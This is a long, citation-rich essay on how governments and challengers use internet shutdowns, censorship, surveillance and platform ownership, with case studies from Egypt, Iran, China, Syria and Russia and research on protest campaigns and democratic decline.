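Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days after Egypt's uprising began, the government ordered the country's internet companies to disconnect. The companies withdrew the routing announcements that other networks need to reach Egyptian addresses, and within about half an hour around 90% of the country's networks were unreachable from the global internet. Mobile companies suspended service too. The shutdown was quick because a handful of companies carried almost all the traffic.

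During the day, protests spread across Cairo and other cities. By 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the blackout had made things worse for President Hosni Mubarak. CBS News reported that he thought it had drawn in people with no interest in politics, who went outside to find relatives and learn what was happening, and had scattered the protests over many places, which were harder to police than one crowd in Tahrir Square. *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* (Gerbaudo, 2013) also argues that the blackout mobilised people.

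But 28 January was a Friday, and activists had already called for a "Friday of Rage" after midday prayers, when crowds would be leaving the mosques. The protests would probably have grown that day anyway. The blackout clearly failed to stop them, but one day in one country is too little evidence that it enlarged them. The government restored the internet on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned nine days later.

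*Unplugging a Nation*, an essay on Egypt's internet shutdown, points out that the government had monitored activists' messages but, unlike China and Iran, had not built a bureaucracy to filter content. It therefore had to disconnect everybody when it wanted to silence activists.

### Iran's two blackouts in 2026

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 among Tehran merchants angry about inflation and the collapsing currency, and soon turned against clerical rule. From 29 December, people in protest areas reported local internet cuts and slowdowns. On 8 January, as the protests peaked, the government took the whole country offline in just over two hours, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). At first it also cut phone lines and the National Information Network, a state-run domestic internet that normally keeps working when foreign connections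 fail.

Nearly all of Iran's foreign internet traffic passes through one state company, an unusually complete chokepoint. Unlike Egypt's providers, this company left in place most of the network announcements that tell other networks where to send data, but discarded the data at the border. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell by 98%, while more than 80% of the country's address blocks still looked connected. This method can fool outside monitors, and it lets officials exempt the users they favour.

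Aceto and colleagues say the January blackout ended on 18 January, when a little traffic briefly returned, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say it ended on 25 January. Even then, the government allowed only approved foreign services, including Google, Gmail and ChatGPT, and blocked WhatsApp. A pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce gave business people access if they proved their identity in person and signed a promise not to misuse it.

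The second blackout began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and lasted until 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days from 1 March, while Amjadi (2026) gives 88 in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. Iran's nationwide shutdown in 2019 lasted about six days.

Iran's January protests had dwindled by 11 January, and monitors recorded only one protest between 14 and 28 January, according to *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), a British government digest. But security forces were also shooting protesters. The government admitted to 3,117 deaths, while a human rights news agency had confirmed 7,002 by 12 February and was investigating more than 11,000 others. Killing on that scale might have emptied the streets even without the internet blackout, so nobody can tell how much the blackout contributed.

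The shutdown made the killings harder to document. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at the time that it was severely hampering the organization's efforts to corroborate them. Evidence can stay lost even after the internet is restored. Good Authority reports that after an earlier crackdown during a blackout, some witnesses said they had deleted their photographs and videos for fear of arrest.

### Satellite links

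Satellite internet bypasses government controls at the border, because a dish on an Iranian roof connects directly to a satellite. Since 2022, activists had smuggled into Iran about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, which is run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink became free to use there during the January blackout, and it carried much of the footage that reached the outside world.

The government jammed the signal, causing up to 80% data loss in some areas but little trouble in others. It also searched for the dishes, which are illegal and hard to hide. Most of the terminals were in larger cities, so little news came out of the small towns where many of the early deaths occurred. Even if ten people had shared each terminal, only about half a million of Iran's 90 million people would have been online, which is enough to get evidence out but not to organise a national movement.

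Starlink is also a chokepoint, but the Iranian government doesn't control it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. Other governments have begun to attack satellite links. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before.

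### Do shutdowns reduce protest?

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns of all kinds in 52 countries in 2025, the most since their campaign began counting in 2016. Of these, 125 took place during armed conflicts and 64 during protests. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. In this count, a brief cut in one Indian district has the same weight as a national blackout. When the Internet Society (2026) counted days instead, China came first because of one very long case.

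The evidence that internet shutdowns stop protests is weak. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) examined daily records of protest around African shutdowns between 2017 and mid-2019 and found that protests often continued as before or grew. *A cork or a faucet?* (Belenkov and Sedashov, 2025) studied Indian districts from 2016 to 2022 and found more protests on the day after a shutdown.

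Neither study proves that shutdowns backfire, because governments order them when they expect unrest. Suppose a district usually has two protests a day. Officials learn that ten are planned for tomorrow and cut the internet, and only six take place. The shutdown prevented four protests, but compared with a usual day, it appears to have tripled them. Belenkov and Sedashov also had no attendance figures, and they suggest that a shutdown might replace one large march with several small ones.

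A government can't count on an internet shutdown to prevent unrest, but a shutdown may still serve its other aims, such as limiting how many people see what happens and slowing the spread of news.

### What Chinese censors delete

China's government has blocked many foreign websites for years, and it makes Chinese internet companies responsible for deleting forbidden posts on their own sites. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts worked out what the censors were looking for in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In the first half of 2011, they used computers to copy posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites soon after publication and check later which had disappeared. About 13% had, most within a day.

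Chinese censors mainly deleted posts about events that had brought people together or might do so, whichever side the posts took. Posts that attacked the government were not much more likely to disappear than posts that praised it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, for example, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in China. Censors deleted posts about the salt, although they had almost nothing to do with politics.

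The three political scientists confirmed this in an experiment published in 2014, in which they wrote posts and submitted them at random to 100 sites. Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other events. The censors seem to have worried more about calls to gather, which help people coordinate, than about complaints, which inform them. Evidence from VK in Russia suggests that their greater concern about coordination was justified.

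The Chinese government may have tolerated a narrower range of criticism than it seemed to. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later showed that much of the criticism that censors left up concerned policies on which the government had invited comments. The data also come from before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe much tighter control of the media and the internet since then.

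### Free access that students did not use

Chinese users can get past the blocks on foreign websites with a virtual private network (VPN). In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave a random selection of about 1,800 university students in Beijing free VPN access for 18 months. Nearly half never activated it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites.

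Chen and Yang also paid some students small sums for answering quizzes based on foreign news reports. The payments stopped after four months, but the students kept reading. They came to know more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. So the students had failed to seek out this news because they didn't know it was worth looking for, not because they were indifferent to it.

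The students' roommates learned a little from them, but not enough for the news to spread far. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many more people had a way round it. However, the experiment took place in a calm period, and people may try harder to get round censorship during a crisis or when they lose something they already use. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during Hong Kong's protests in 2014, many users got virtual private networks to keep using it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that these users then visited other blocked sites, including political ones, so censorship seems to work best when it blocks sites that people don't already use.

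### What rulers learn from open discussion

A government that deletes every complaint also loses information. Complaints from angry residents can reveal strikes and bribes that provincial officials have reason to hide from their superiors in Beijing. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu examined 13.2 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017). Between 2009 and 2013, millions of posts discussed protests and even more accused officials of corruption. The posts helped predict where protests would break out and which officials would later face charges.

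Weibo gave China's rulers earlier warning of unrest, but it also led to more of it. In a 2024 study, the same economists measured how many posts people in one Chinese city forwarded from another as the site grew. Protests and strikes spread more readily between cities with closer links on Weibo, even though the site carried hardly any explicit calls to organise. Reading about a strike elsewhere was apparently enough to prompt another.

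### From public services to arrests

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that better information encourages governments to arrest complainers rather than fix their complaints. Suppose 1,000 people in a county are unhappy, and 20 of them would organise a protest that the rest might join. An official who can't identify the 20 has to improve services for everyone to keep the other 980 at home. Identifying the 20 lets the official arrest them instead, which is much cheaper.

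Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, which connected police databases to identity scanners in hotels, stations and internet cafés, and to software that monitored websites. If someone on a police blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted police in their home area, who could stop the trip. Some places finished their systems earlier than others, so Xu could use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a finished system.

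After the first phase, counties with completed systems increased their spending on public security by about 4 to 12% more than other counties, while their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. A later phase added street cameras, and counties that got them early had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, but it is closer to a 73% increase.

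The study's weakest part is how it identified the counties that finished the first phase early. Xu used 40 prefectures that had won government awards for their work on the project, but those prefectures may have had ambitious police chiefs who would have obtained bigger budgets anyway. The evidence on prisoners is stronger, because prisoner numbers had changed in almost the same way in the areas being compared before the cameras arrived.

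By 2017 the difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that people had learned to hide. The effect on ordinary people may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow rules more carefully at first, but that they relax as they get used to it.

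### Internet access and killing in Syria

Shutting down the internet and monitoring it are to some extent alternatives, because a government that cuts off access also loses the messages it could have read. In Syria's civil war, this choice affected how the government killed people. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) used a computer program to sort descriptions of tens of thousands of killings by government forces into targeted killings, such as the execution of a particular activist, and untargeted ones, such as the shelling of a neighbourhood. A larger share of the killings was targeted where the internet worked better.

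Gohdes's explanation is that the government used online surveillance to identify whom to kill, especially in areas it did not fully control. But the army may have cut connections in places it had already decided to bombard. Records from disconnected areas may also be less detailed, which would make targeted killings harder to recognise.

Earlier work by Gohdes found that the Syrian government killed more people just before and during national shutdowns between 2011 and 2013, according to the digital rights group EFF. That fits the army using shutdowns to disrupt rebels' communications as it attacks. In Myanmar, an aid worker in Tamu township told reporters in January 2025 that residents watched their phones and ran to underground shelters as soon as the signal dropped, because they expected an airstrike.

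### How the Kremlin's allies acquired VK

A government has less need to block or hack a social network if its allies own it. During the Russian protests of December 2011, the security service asked Pavel Durov, founder of the social network VK, to close opposition groups on the site. He publicly refused. But Durov owned only about 12% of the company. In April 2013 two co-founders sold 48% to an investment fund whose head sat on the board of Rosneft, the state oil company. Another 40% already belonged to Mail.ru, an internet company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin.

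Durov later said that in December 2013 the security service also demanded personal data on the organisers of VK groups supporting the protests in Kyiv. He refused again and sold his shares the next month to an associate of Usmanov. In April 2014 he lost his job as chief executive and then left Russia. Mail.ru bought the rest of VK that September. In 2021 control passed to companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom, and the son of one of President Putin's most senior aides became chief executive. VK now makes Max, the messaging app that Russia requires on new phones.

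In 2023 Citizen Lab compared what the Russian social network VK showed to users in Russia and in Canada. VK mostly blocked music videos and other entertainment in Canada, but in Russia it blocked nearly 95,000 videos, along with independent news organisations and material about protests and Ukraine. The study can't separate the effect of VK's ownership from that of Russian law, which threatens any company that refuses to remove banned material. But Facebook refused some of the same demands and Russia blocked it, while VK complied and remained available to tens of millions of people.

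### Can a government afford to cut the connection?

The political scientist Steven Feldstein writes about the "dictator's digital dilemma": a regime needs the internet for its economy, but its opponents can use it too. Egypt's government abandoned its internet shutdown after five days. A government can limit the economic damage by cutting only mobile internet, which most ordinary people use, and leaving the fixed lines that businesses rely on. Rydzak and colleagues report that Ethiopia moved from national shutdowns to mobile-only ones.

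Domestic platforms also make shutdowns easier to sustain. Iran's National Information Network kept government and other critical services running during the long blackout, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka consider it the foundation for prolonged shutdowns. According to Access Now (2026), Russia repeatedly cut mobile internet in 2025, citing drone threats among other reasons. Russia then drew up lists of domestic sites, including VK, that should keep working during the cuts.

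These substitutes are still incomplete. Iranians could not use a domestic network to sell to foreign customers or work for foreign employers. *Widespread Internet Disruption* (Gooya News, August 2026) described months of damage to online businesses and renewed slowdowns. The government let certain groups buy a less restricted service called Internet Pro, while others paid heavily to get it illegally. Selling exceptions keeps some of the economy going and gives people with access a reason not to offend the officials who grant it.

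China has gone furthest towards solving this dilemma. Its people shop, pay bills and talk to their families on Chinese apps, so most of them lose little when the government blocks Facebook, and the companies that run the apps must obey the censors. But China began early and had a huge market to offer its own companies. When Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms at once, it had no popular domestic apps to replace them. Domestic platforms have eased the dilemma a great deal for China and partly for Iran and Russia, but few other countries could build them.

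### Buying control from abroad

Governments that can't build such systems can buy them. In Ecuador, according to USIP, a Chinese-made camera network installed for emergency services also sent footage to domestic intelligence. Governments can now also buy equipment for controlling a country's whole internet. In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, who helped design China's national internet filter. Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with systems that could inspect traffic, block virtual private networks and trace activity to individual users.

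Western companies sell this equipment too. Amnesty International found that Pakistan had bought an earlier filter from the Canadian company Sandvine, and that the newer Geedge system used American and French components. A separate system that used German technology let Pakistan's security services monitor at least four million mobile phones at once. The Associated Press reported the same month that American companies had helped build China's police surveillance over several decades.

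Reporters can find out what equipment a government bought more easily than what the government achieved with it. Governments still need engineers to update filters and police to arrest suspects. Those that bought the equipment also continue to shut down the internet. Pakistan had 20 shutdowns in 2025, and Myanmar, where the army has lost control of much of the country, had more than any other country.

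## Have digitally organised movements changed who holds power?

Protest has become a more common way for dictatorships to end. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. But people have also tried to end dictatorships through protest far more often, and a smaller share of their attempts now succeed.

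### How often mass campaigns win

The best-known counts come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who began building a database with Maria Stephan in 2006. It covers campaigns of at least 1,000 people that try to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 such campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent. Among those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. From the 1960s until about 2010, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40%, reaching 65% in the 1990s. After 2010 it fell below 34%, and the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. Meanwhile, people started 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from the previous record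 of 60 in the 2000s.

There is no published success rate for the 2020s yet. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) repeats the 34% figure, and the newest data in Chenoweth's *Data Projects* stop at 2019, before the uprisings in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. Chenoweth told the economist Paul Krugman in October 2025 (*Talking With Erica Chenoweth*) that autocratic governments were still winning more often than they used to. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. That is much bleaker than a 34% success rate, and the two figures can't be based on the same campaigns and the same definition of success, so the published 34% is safer to use.

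Some victories look more lasting than they were because of how success is defined. Chenoweth's examples of autocracies that gave way to nonviolent movements include Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, but the army took power again in 2013. In Sudan, protesters brought down Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, but the generals seized full control in 2021 and a civil war began in 2023. Even lasting gains can be narrower than protesters hoped. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) cites a study of 209 nonviolent campaigns, which found that campaigns with many young people at the front were more likely to win, but that youth unemployment was no better in the following years.

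The counts also leave out movements that only want a government to change a policy. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) lists 2,734 mass movements between 1955 and 2018, most of which wanted reform. A technology might help people win concessions even if it rarely helps them replace a ruler, and the 34% figure would not include those successes.

Researchers dispute whether nonviolent campaigns work better than violent ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data behind Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that made the comparison famous. They report that the book misstated some results and that its conclusion does not hold after modest changes to the statistics. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026, and they described the evidence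 as "surprisingly strong" in the title of a paper published that August. The dispute does not directly affect the finding that both kinds of campaign now work less often than before.

### Why the success rate fell

In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mostly on changes in the movements. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign fell from 2.7% of the country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on marches and less on strikes, which cost a government and its business allies more. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and governments use such violence to justify crackdowns. Social media made it easier for organisers to assemble a crowd and for the police to watch it.

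By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments had learned. Campaigns often win when soldiers or police refuse to attack the crowd. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on protesters, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Rulers have since purged officers whose loyalty they doubt, trained the rest to resist sympathy for protesters, and brought in forces from abroad. When protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, Saudi Arabia sent troops, who were unlikely to have friends or relatives among the protesters.

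The timing suggests that social media did not start the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success rate. Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the rate has been falling since 2001, three years before Facebook launched. Armed campaigns began losing more often in the 1970s, decades before social media.

Part of the decline may also come from the way the rate is calculated. Suppose 60 campaigns in one decade produce 30 wins, a rate of 50%. In the next decade, phones and social media add 36 weaker campaigns that would once have ended before reaching 1,000 people, and two of them win. The rate drops to 33%, even though there are two more wins. Additional weak campaigns would also explain why the average campaign shrank even as crowds became easier to gather.

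Chenoweth doubted that the decline was only a statistical effect, because armed campaigns had also become less successful even as they grew rarer. That is a fair point, but armed groups had a separate problem, since the United States and the Soviet Union stopped arming dozens of them after the Cold War. The falling success rate is therefore good evidence that a typical campaign now has a worse chance of succeeding, but weak evidence that digital tools have made challengers worse off overall.

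### Can a crowd negotiate?

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave an influential account of what digital organising leaves out. When civil rights leaders brought about 250,000 people to Washington in August 1963, they had to arrange buses, lunches, lavatories and a sound system without email or mobile phones. This took months of work by people who had already spent years organising together. Through that work they learned to divide up tasks, settle arguments and make decisions that others would accept. The size of the march also showed politicians that its organisers could do other difficult things, such as run a boycott or turn out voters.

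A movement that grows through social media can gather the same number of people in a few days, but it then has no agreed way to make its first serious decision. Tufekci calls the result a "tactical freeze", in which the movement keeps repeating the protest that made it famous because it cannot agree on anything else.

Suppose Ana's message brings 100,000 people to the square, and the mayor offers a recount if they go home by midnight. Ana can't accept on behalf of people she has never met. The mayor also has little reason to make a generous offer, because nobody can promise that the crowd will leave in exchange, or that it will come back if he breaks his word.

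In June 2013, a small protest against building over Gezi Park in Istanbul grew into weeks of demonstrations across Turkey. The government met several groups connected with the protest, but none of them could speak for everyone in the park. The police cleared the park while the occupiers were still debating how to respond. The park survived, which was a real concession, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the prime minister they were protesting against, won the presidency the following year.

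Many activists now treat 3.5% of the population as a target for participation. In Chenoweth and Stephan's original data, no campaign failed once that share had taken part at its peak. But Chenoweth told Krugman that none of those movements had been aiming for 3.5%. They reached it after years of building alliances and winning over people inside the regime, so the size of the crowd partly reflected that work. Tufekci's argument helps to explain why a crowd of the same size that gathers in a week may not have the same support behind it. The rule has also had exceptions. About 7% of Bahrainis took part in the protests that began in 2011, and the monarchy is still in place.

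South Korea is a good test because its movement was fast and won. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. In Chenoweth's account, trade unions quickly called people to parliament, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike. Yoon backed down within hours. The unions and their allies kept up the pressure until parliament impeached him. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and the opposition's candidate won the presidency in June.

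When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, phones and livestreams helped people reach the parliament in the middle of the night, but the unions could also threaten a strike, which would do more damage than another march. This is what Tufekci would expect. Chenoweth, however, probably gives the strike threat too much credit for what happened on the first night. Members of parliament climbed fences to get past the police, and before dawn they voted to end martial law. The constitution obliged Yoon to obey that vote. South Korea's challengers had a parliamentary majority and an independent court on their side, and most people who face an autocrat have neither.

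Leaderless movements can still bring down governments, as they did in Nepal, Bangladesh and Madagascar. Chenoweth and Cebul argue that such movements mobilise faster and are harder to crush, but struggle to contain violence or make promises in negotiations. In all three countries, the people who ended up in power already had an organisation behind them: a party with seats in parliament in Nepal, a long-established party in Bangladesh and an army unit in Madagascar. Tufekci's argument therefore seems better at explaining who takes over than whether a ruler falls.

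Having an organisation is not always enough, though. An association of Sudanese doctors, teachers and other professionals led much of the 2019 uprising. Its coalition negotiated a detailed agreement to share power with the army, but the generals broke it two years later.

### Does internet access help challengers in autocracies?

Political scientists have compared many countries to find out how the internet usually affects politics. In *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?*, Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann (2015) studied which autocracies expanded internet access and how their political institutions changed afterwards. They found that the governments keenest to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet. Those governments may have expected to control it, or to gain more from it than their opponents would. Rød and Weidmann found no effect of internet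 access on movement towards democracy.

Protest is more common than a change of political system, so its causes are easier to study. *Modelling Temporal Dynamics* (Kuznetsova and Tolbert, 2023) compared internet use with news reports of anti-government protests by 50 or more people in 151 countries. Between 1990 and 2010, autocracies had more protests as a larger share of their people went online, while established democracies did not. From 2011 to 2020, growing internet use had no detectable effect on the number of protests in either group.

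Kuznetsova and Tolbert's results suggest that before 2010, growth in internet use had a modest effect on the number of protests in a country halfway up the democracy scale. They write that a 1% rise in use added 0.31 protests a year, but they measured use on a logarithmic scale, so the 0.31 probably refers to use growing to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If it did refer to a 1% rise, the effect would be enormous, because doubling internet use would add more than 20 protests a year.

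The article's results for mobile phones are less consistent. Its summary says that phones increased protest in autocracies before 2010, but the detailed results show no clear effect there until after 2010, and that effect was small.

Kuznetsova and Tolbert think the internet stopped producing extra protests because autocrats learned to control it. This fits Russia, which left the internet fairly free until the protests of 2011 and 2012. But when they tested the idea directly, a country's level of censorship made little difference to the effect of internet access on protests. They suggest that propaganda and distraction, which they did not measure, may work better than blocking. Another possible explanation is that people who joined the internet later were less interested in politics than those who joined first.

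Weidmann and Rød reached a different result in a later book. It covered 1,564 cities in 61 countries between 2005 and 2012, and found that cities in autocracies had fewer protests where there was more internet traffic. Kuznetsova and Tolbert counted people who used the internet, while the book counted active internet addresses in each city. Neither study had an instrumental variable like lightning or Durov's fellow students, and their disagreement is another reason not to rely heavily on either.

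### Does digital repression keep rulers in power?

Frantz and colleagues measured what governments do online rather than how many people use the internet. They gave each dictatorship from 2001 to 2017 a single score that combined experts' ratings of six practices, including filtering websites, monitoring social media and shutting down the internet. They then tested whether a dictatorship had fewer protests after its own score rose.

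In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58% chance of at least one protest. A one-point rise in its digital repression score, a fairly large change, lowered that chance by about 4 to 6 percentage points the next year. Cambodia shows how this might work. After a disputed election in 2013, the government briefly blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online, and took more control over telecoms companies. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used force against protesters, so the fall can't be attributed to digital repression alone.

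Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase too, so online surveillance did not generally replace violence. They suggest that surveillance helps governments find the people they most want to hurt, and that violence then does governments less political damage because fewer bystanders become victims. In Egypt, for example, officials used software hidden on dissidents' phones to choose whom to arrest.

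It is much less clear that digital repression keeps a regime in power. About 3.7% of the dictatorships collapsed in a typical year. Those that scored one point higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used other standard methods. When they followed the same regimes over time, the effect was close to zero. Only 41 regimes collapsed during the whole period, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also ended in 2017, before governments had much of the filtering equipment and facial recognition they use now.

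### Different effects in autocracies and democracies

In a *Nature Human Behaviour* review, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues examined 496 articles on digital media and politics. Studies of autocracies and newer democracies often linked digital media to more political participation and better access to information. In established democracies, studies more often linked it to falling trust in institutions, support for populists and hostility between political camps.

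One plausible reason, as with 3G, is that people learn more online where the government controls the newspapers. The review counts falling trust as bad for democracy, but distrust of an autocrat may lead people to resist him. So falling trust could help democrats in one country and would-be autocrats in another.

Most of the 496 articles in the review report correlations, and researchers have studied established democracies far more than autocracies. Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that only two of them used methods designed to identify causes of participation in protest. The review is therefore better evidence of correlations than of the effects of digital media.

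### Democracy has declined as internet use has grown

The internet reached most of the world during a bad period for democracy. In 2000 about 7% of people used it, and by 2019 about 57% did. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures from V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems. At the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Autocracies had 74% of the world's population, up from 50% in 2005. Over the same 20 years, the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 to 44, and the number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

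The size of the decline in democracy depends on whether the average gives equal weight to countries or to people. With countries weighted equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by 10% from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. With people weighted equally, it has fallen by 30% from its 2003 peak, back to its 1978 level. The difference comes from a few very large countries. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, and V-Dem has reclassified it from a democracy to an autocracy since 2005. That change accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in the share of people living under autocracy.

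Some political scientists doubt that the decline in democracy is as large as V-Dem reports. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, changed little in the decade before their study, and that the experts who rate countries for V-Dem may have become more pessimistic.

Even if the decline is as large as it looks, the rise in internet use over the same period is almost no evidence that the internet caused it. Counted by country, democracy was still advancing until 2012, when about a third of the world was already online, so anyone comparing the two trends that year would have concluded that the internet was good for democracy. Nearly everyone is online in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the three most democratic countries in V-Dem's ratings. The financial crisis of 2008, China's growing power and a series of military coups in Africa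 also happened in these years, and a single worldwide trend isn't enough to separate their effects from the internet's.

Causation could also run the other way, since Rød and Weidmann found that some of the most controlling governments were the most willing to introduce the internet. The studies of VK and 3G avoid many of these problems, so they are better evidence than the global trend, but they measured protests, trust and votes over a few years. A governing party that loses votes because of 3G may be replaced by reformers or by a leader who dismantles the courts. V-Dem's rating would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

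## Which conditions decided who gained?

Comparing individual cases may reveal more than a worldwide trend does. Challengers gained something early from all five technologies. Governments responded each time, but their responses varied in how long they took and how much of the challengers' gains they reversed.

| Technology | Early gain to challengers | Governments' main response | Time before the response took hold | Later balance |
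|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Reformers won over many German cities from the 1520s | Lists of forbidden books and licensing of printers | About 27 years, from Luther's theses (1517) to the Paris index (1544) | The Church permanently lost much of Germany, and princes took much of its wealth |
| Encryption | Exiles and dissidents could write to one another privately | Metadata, spyware and blocking of apps | Almost none, because phone companies already held metadata when encrypted apps became common | Ordinary members of a movement are safer, its organisers much less so |
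| Cheap cameras | Proof of police abuse and a few convictions | Facial recognition and control of official footage | About 25 years, from the Rodney King video (1991) to Chinese police purchases in the mid-2010s | Abuse is easier to expose, and crowds are easier to identify |
| Mobile phones | More protest in Africa during recessions | Location records and registration of SIM cards | About 10 years, from the protests in Manila (2001) to the arrests in Minsk (2010) | Mixed, depending largely on what the state can do with the information |
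| Social media | More and larger protests, as in Russia in 2011 | Censorship, friendly owners and shutdowns | About 2 years in Russia, from the protests to the sale of VK shares (2013) | Some governments still fall, but most campaigns fail |

The times are rough because they depend on which events mark the start and the end. For printing, counting from Gutenberg's Bible instead of Luther's theses would give 89 years. Governments do seem to respond faster than they once did, probably because phone networks and social media sites belong to companies that follow government orders.

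At least six conditions might explain who gained. Two concern supply, namely whether anyone controlled a chokepoint and whether suppliers and governments competed with one another. Two more are whether using the technology left records and whether the state could act on what it learned. The other two are how angry and organised people already were and how badly the ruler needed the technology.

### Chokepoints and rival suppliers

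Encryption is easier for a government to control when it depends on one company. Nobody could recall the encryption program PGP once copies were on computers around the world. But only Apple ran the encrypted backups that the British government wanted to read in 2025, and its British customers lost their strongest protection.

Egypt is the clearest counterexample to this condition. Its government could switch off most of the internet within half an hour, but Hosni Mubarak still fell from power.

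The state does not always control the chokepoint, which helps whichever side can defend it. The Taliban could order Afghan phone companies to switch off their masts at night. In India, the Naxalites, a Maoist rebel movement, also attacked masts, and Shapiro and Siegel report that the government planned to build new ones inside police bases.

Competition among Germany's many rulers and printing firms made printing hard to control there. In England, a single guild policed the trade for the Crown, and pamphlets flooded the market only after that system broke down in 1641.

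People may also use a rival source for something other than politics. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which their government could not censor, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference and formerly secret surveys, and found that West German television made viewers more supportive of the communist regime. The likely reason is that many people watched it for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear.

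West German television might still have helped people organise when the regime weakened in 1989. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern looked for such an effect in *How did West German TV affect East German protests* and found no evidence of one. Competition between jurisdictions makes forbidden material available without making people want it. The students in Beijing who ignored their free VPNs behaved much like the East Germans.

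### Records, and the ability to use them

The security service could trace people who carried phones to the 2010 demonstration in Minsk, whereas a villager who heard one of Luther's pamphlets read aloud at an inn left no record of being there. These cases are nearly five centuries apart and differ in many other ways, so two messaging apps under the same American law make a closer comparison. WhatsApp can tell investigators whom a user contacts, while Signal keeps almost no such records.

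But having the records is not enough to keep a government in power. Phones near the clashes in Kyiv received a threatening text in 2014, but President Viktor Yanukovych still lost office.

The same is true of other information. Differences in state capacity are the most plausible reason new phone masts reduced insurgent attacks in Iraq but seem to have made armed conflict somewhat more likely in Africa.

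Knowing a great deal about its opponents did not keep East Germany's government in power. In 1989 its secret police had one employee or informer for every 57 people, and few governments have ever known more about their opponents. That October, security forces stood by while some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

State capacity is also hard to judge independently of the result, because a government may be called capable only because it won. Shapiro and Siegel warn that nobody can score it in a comparable way across conflicts.

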